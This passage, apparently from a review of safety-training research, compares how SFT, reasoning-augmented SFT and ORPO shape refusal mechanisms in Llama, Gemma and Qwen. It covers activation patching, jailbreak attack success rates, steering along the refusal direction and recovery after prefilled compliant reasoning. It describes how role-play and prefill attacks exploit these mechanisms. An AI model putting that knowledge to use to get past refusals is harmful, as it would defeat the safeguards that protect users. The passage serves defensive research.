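$$\Delta = \frac{S_{\text{replaced}} - S_{\text{harmful}}}{S_{\text{harmless}} - S_{\text{harmful}}}$$

This is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it makes the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt. They then repeated the procedure for individual attention heads, which move information between tokens, and individual MLP blocks, which process each token's hidden state separately.

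In Llama, an attention head that works against refusal had the largest effect after SFT ($-0.33$) and a weaker one after reasoning-augmented SFT ($-0.20$) and ORPO ($-0.15$). The MLP block in layer 31 had the largest effect after reasoning-augmented SFT ($+0.90$), while ORPO's effects were spread over several MLP blocks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that relying on attention heads makes the SFT models more vulnerable to role play and similar attacks.

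The training method clearly changed the computation, but the changes don't match the differences in robustness very well. SFT and ORPO produced similar refusal directions and, on Gemma, similarly even effects across components, yet the ASR on WildJailbreak was 44.2% for SFT and 3.4% for ORPO. On Qwen, MLP blocks dominated after all three kinds of training, but ORPO's ASR was about half that of the other two. The measurements are also somewhat noisy. When the researchers ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

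They also tested whether strengthening the refusal direction while a model runs would make the model safer. In reasoning-augmented Gemma, strengthening it in the layers where it was strongest lowered the attack success rate by 18.8 points, compared with 5.8 points in the layers where replacing the hidden state had the largest effect. For Qwen after SFT, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. These models could apparently have refused more of the disguised requests than they did, which resembles the earlier evidence that models detect harm in a prefilled answer without acting on it.

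This explanation differs most from exposure bias in what it predicts for models that never practise recovery. If the mechanism matters most, some of these models should still recover well. ACT uses no answers in training, yet its models kept refusing after researchers inserted compliant reasoning. This result is harder to explain by exposure bias than any of Nguyen and colleagues' results, which include no prefill test.

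An advocate of exposure bias can reply that training produces mechanisms. Ordinary refusal training could build a robust mechanism through practice at compliant prefixes, even if ACT can build one more directly. Nguyen and colleagues left out methods that generate new answers during training because those would have made their comparison harder to interpret. They therefore can't tell whether on-policy sampling produces a different mechanism.

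### Which explanations can hold together

The exposure-bias hypothesis claims that models need training at compliant prefixes and that those prefixes should come from the model's own samples. The rival explanations affect these two claims differently.

| Rival explanation | Need for training at compliant prefixes | Value of the model's own samples |
|---|---|---|
| Small gradients | Compatible, since a refusal placed there gives a strong gradient | Limited where the model never recovers, on Young's account |
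| Unfamiliar prompts | Compatible, since training can lack both prompts and answer prefixes | Competes, if stored answers to more varied prompts work as well |
| Type of feedback | Compatible, since useful feedback may still have to reach those prefixes | Competes directly |
| Internal mechanism | Competes where models recover without practice, as after ACT | Unknown, since Nguyen and colleagues tested only stored answers |

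An experiment could separate most of these explanations by training copies of one model on the same attacked prompts. Some copies would learn from stored answers and others from answers they wrote themselves, all with the same loss. Giving some copies only half of the prompts would show how much prompt coverage adds. The researchers would then measure recovery after plain and attacked prompts, comparing only models that refuse similar numbers of harmless requests.
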